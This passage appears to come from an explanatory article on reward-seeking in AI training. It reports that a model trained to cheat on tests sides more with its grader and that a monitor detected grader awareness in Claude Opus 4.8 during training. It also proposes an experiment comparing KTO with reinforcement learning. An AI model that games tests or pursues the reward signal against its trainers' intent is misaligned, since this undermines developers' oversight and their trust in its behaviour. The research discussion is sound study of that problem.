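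A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests was also more likely to side with its grader. Its two copies differed by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

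These results support a concern that an agent trained with approval as reward may learn to pursue the signal even when it conflicts with what the trainer wants. The grader was automated, so the results are not direct evidence about human approval. A reward model that predicts people's ratings could also serve as a grader, but the experiments did not test whether training on its predicted ratings has the same effect.

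They also did not compare rewards with labels. In Advise, the designer writes the rule that turns labels into behaviour, so the agent cannot learn to seek praise for its own sake. KTO, like reinforcement learning, adjusts the parameters of a large network, so calling its signal a label does not determine what the network learns to pursue. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same ratings, one with KTO and the other with reinforcement learning, and using Højmark and colleagues' method to measure how strongly each sides with its grader.
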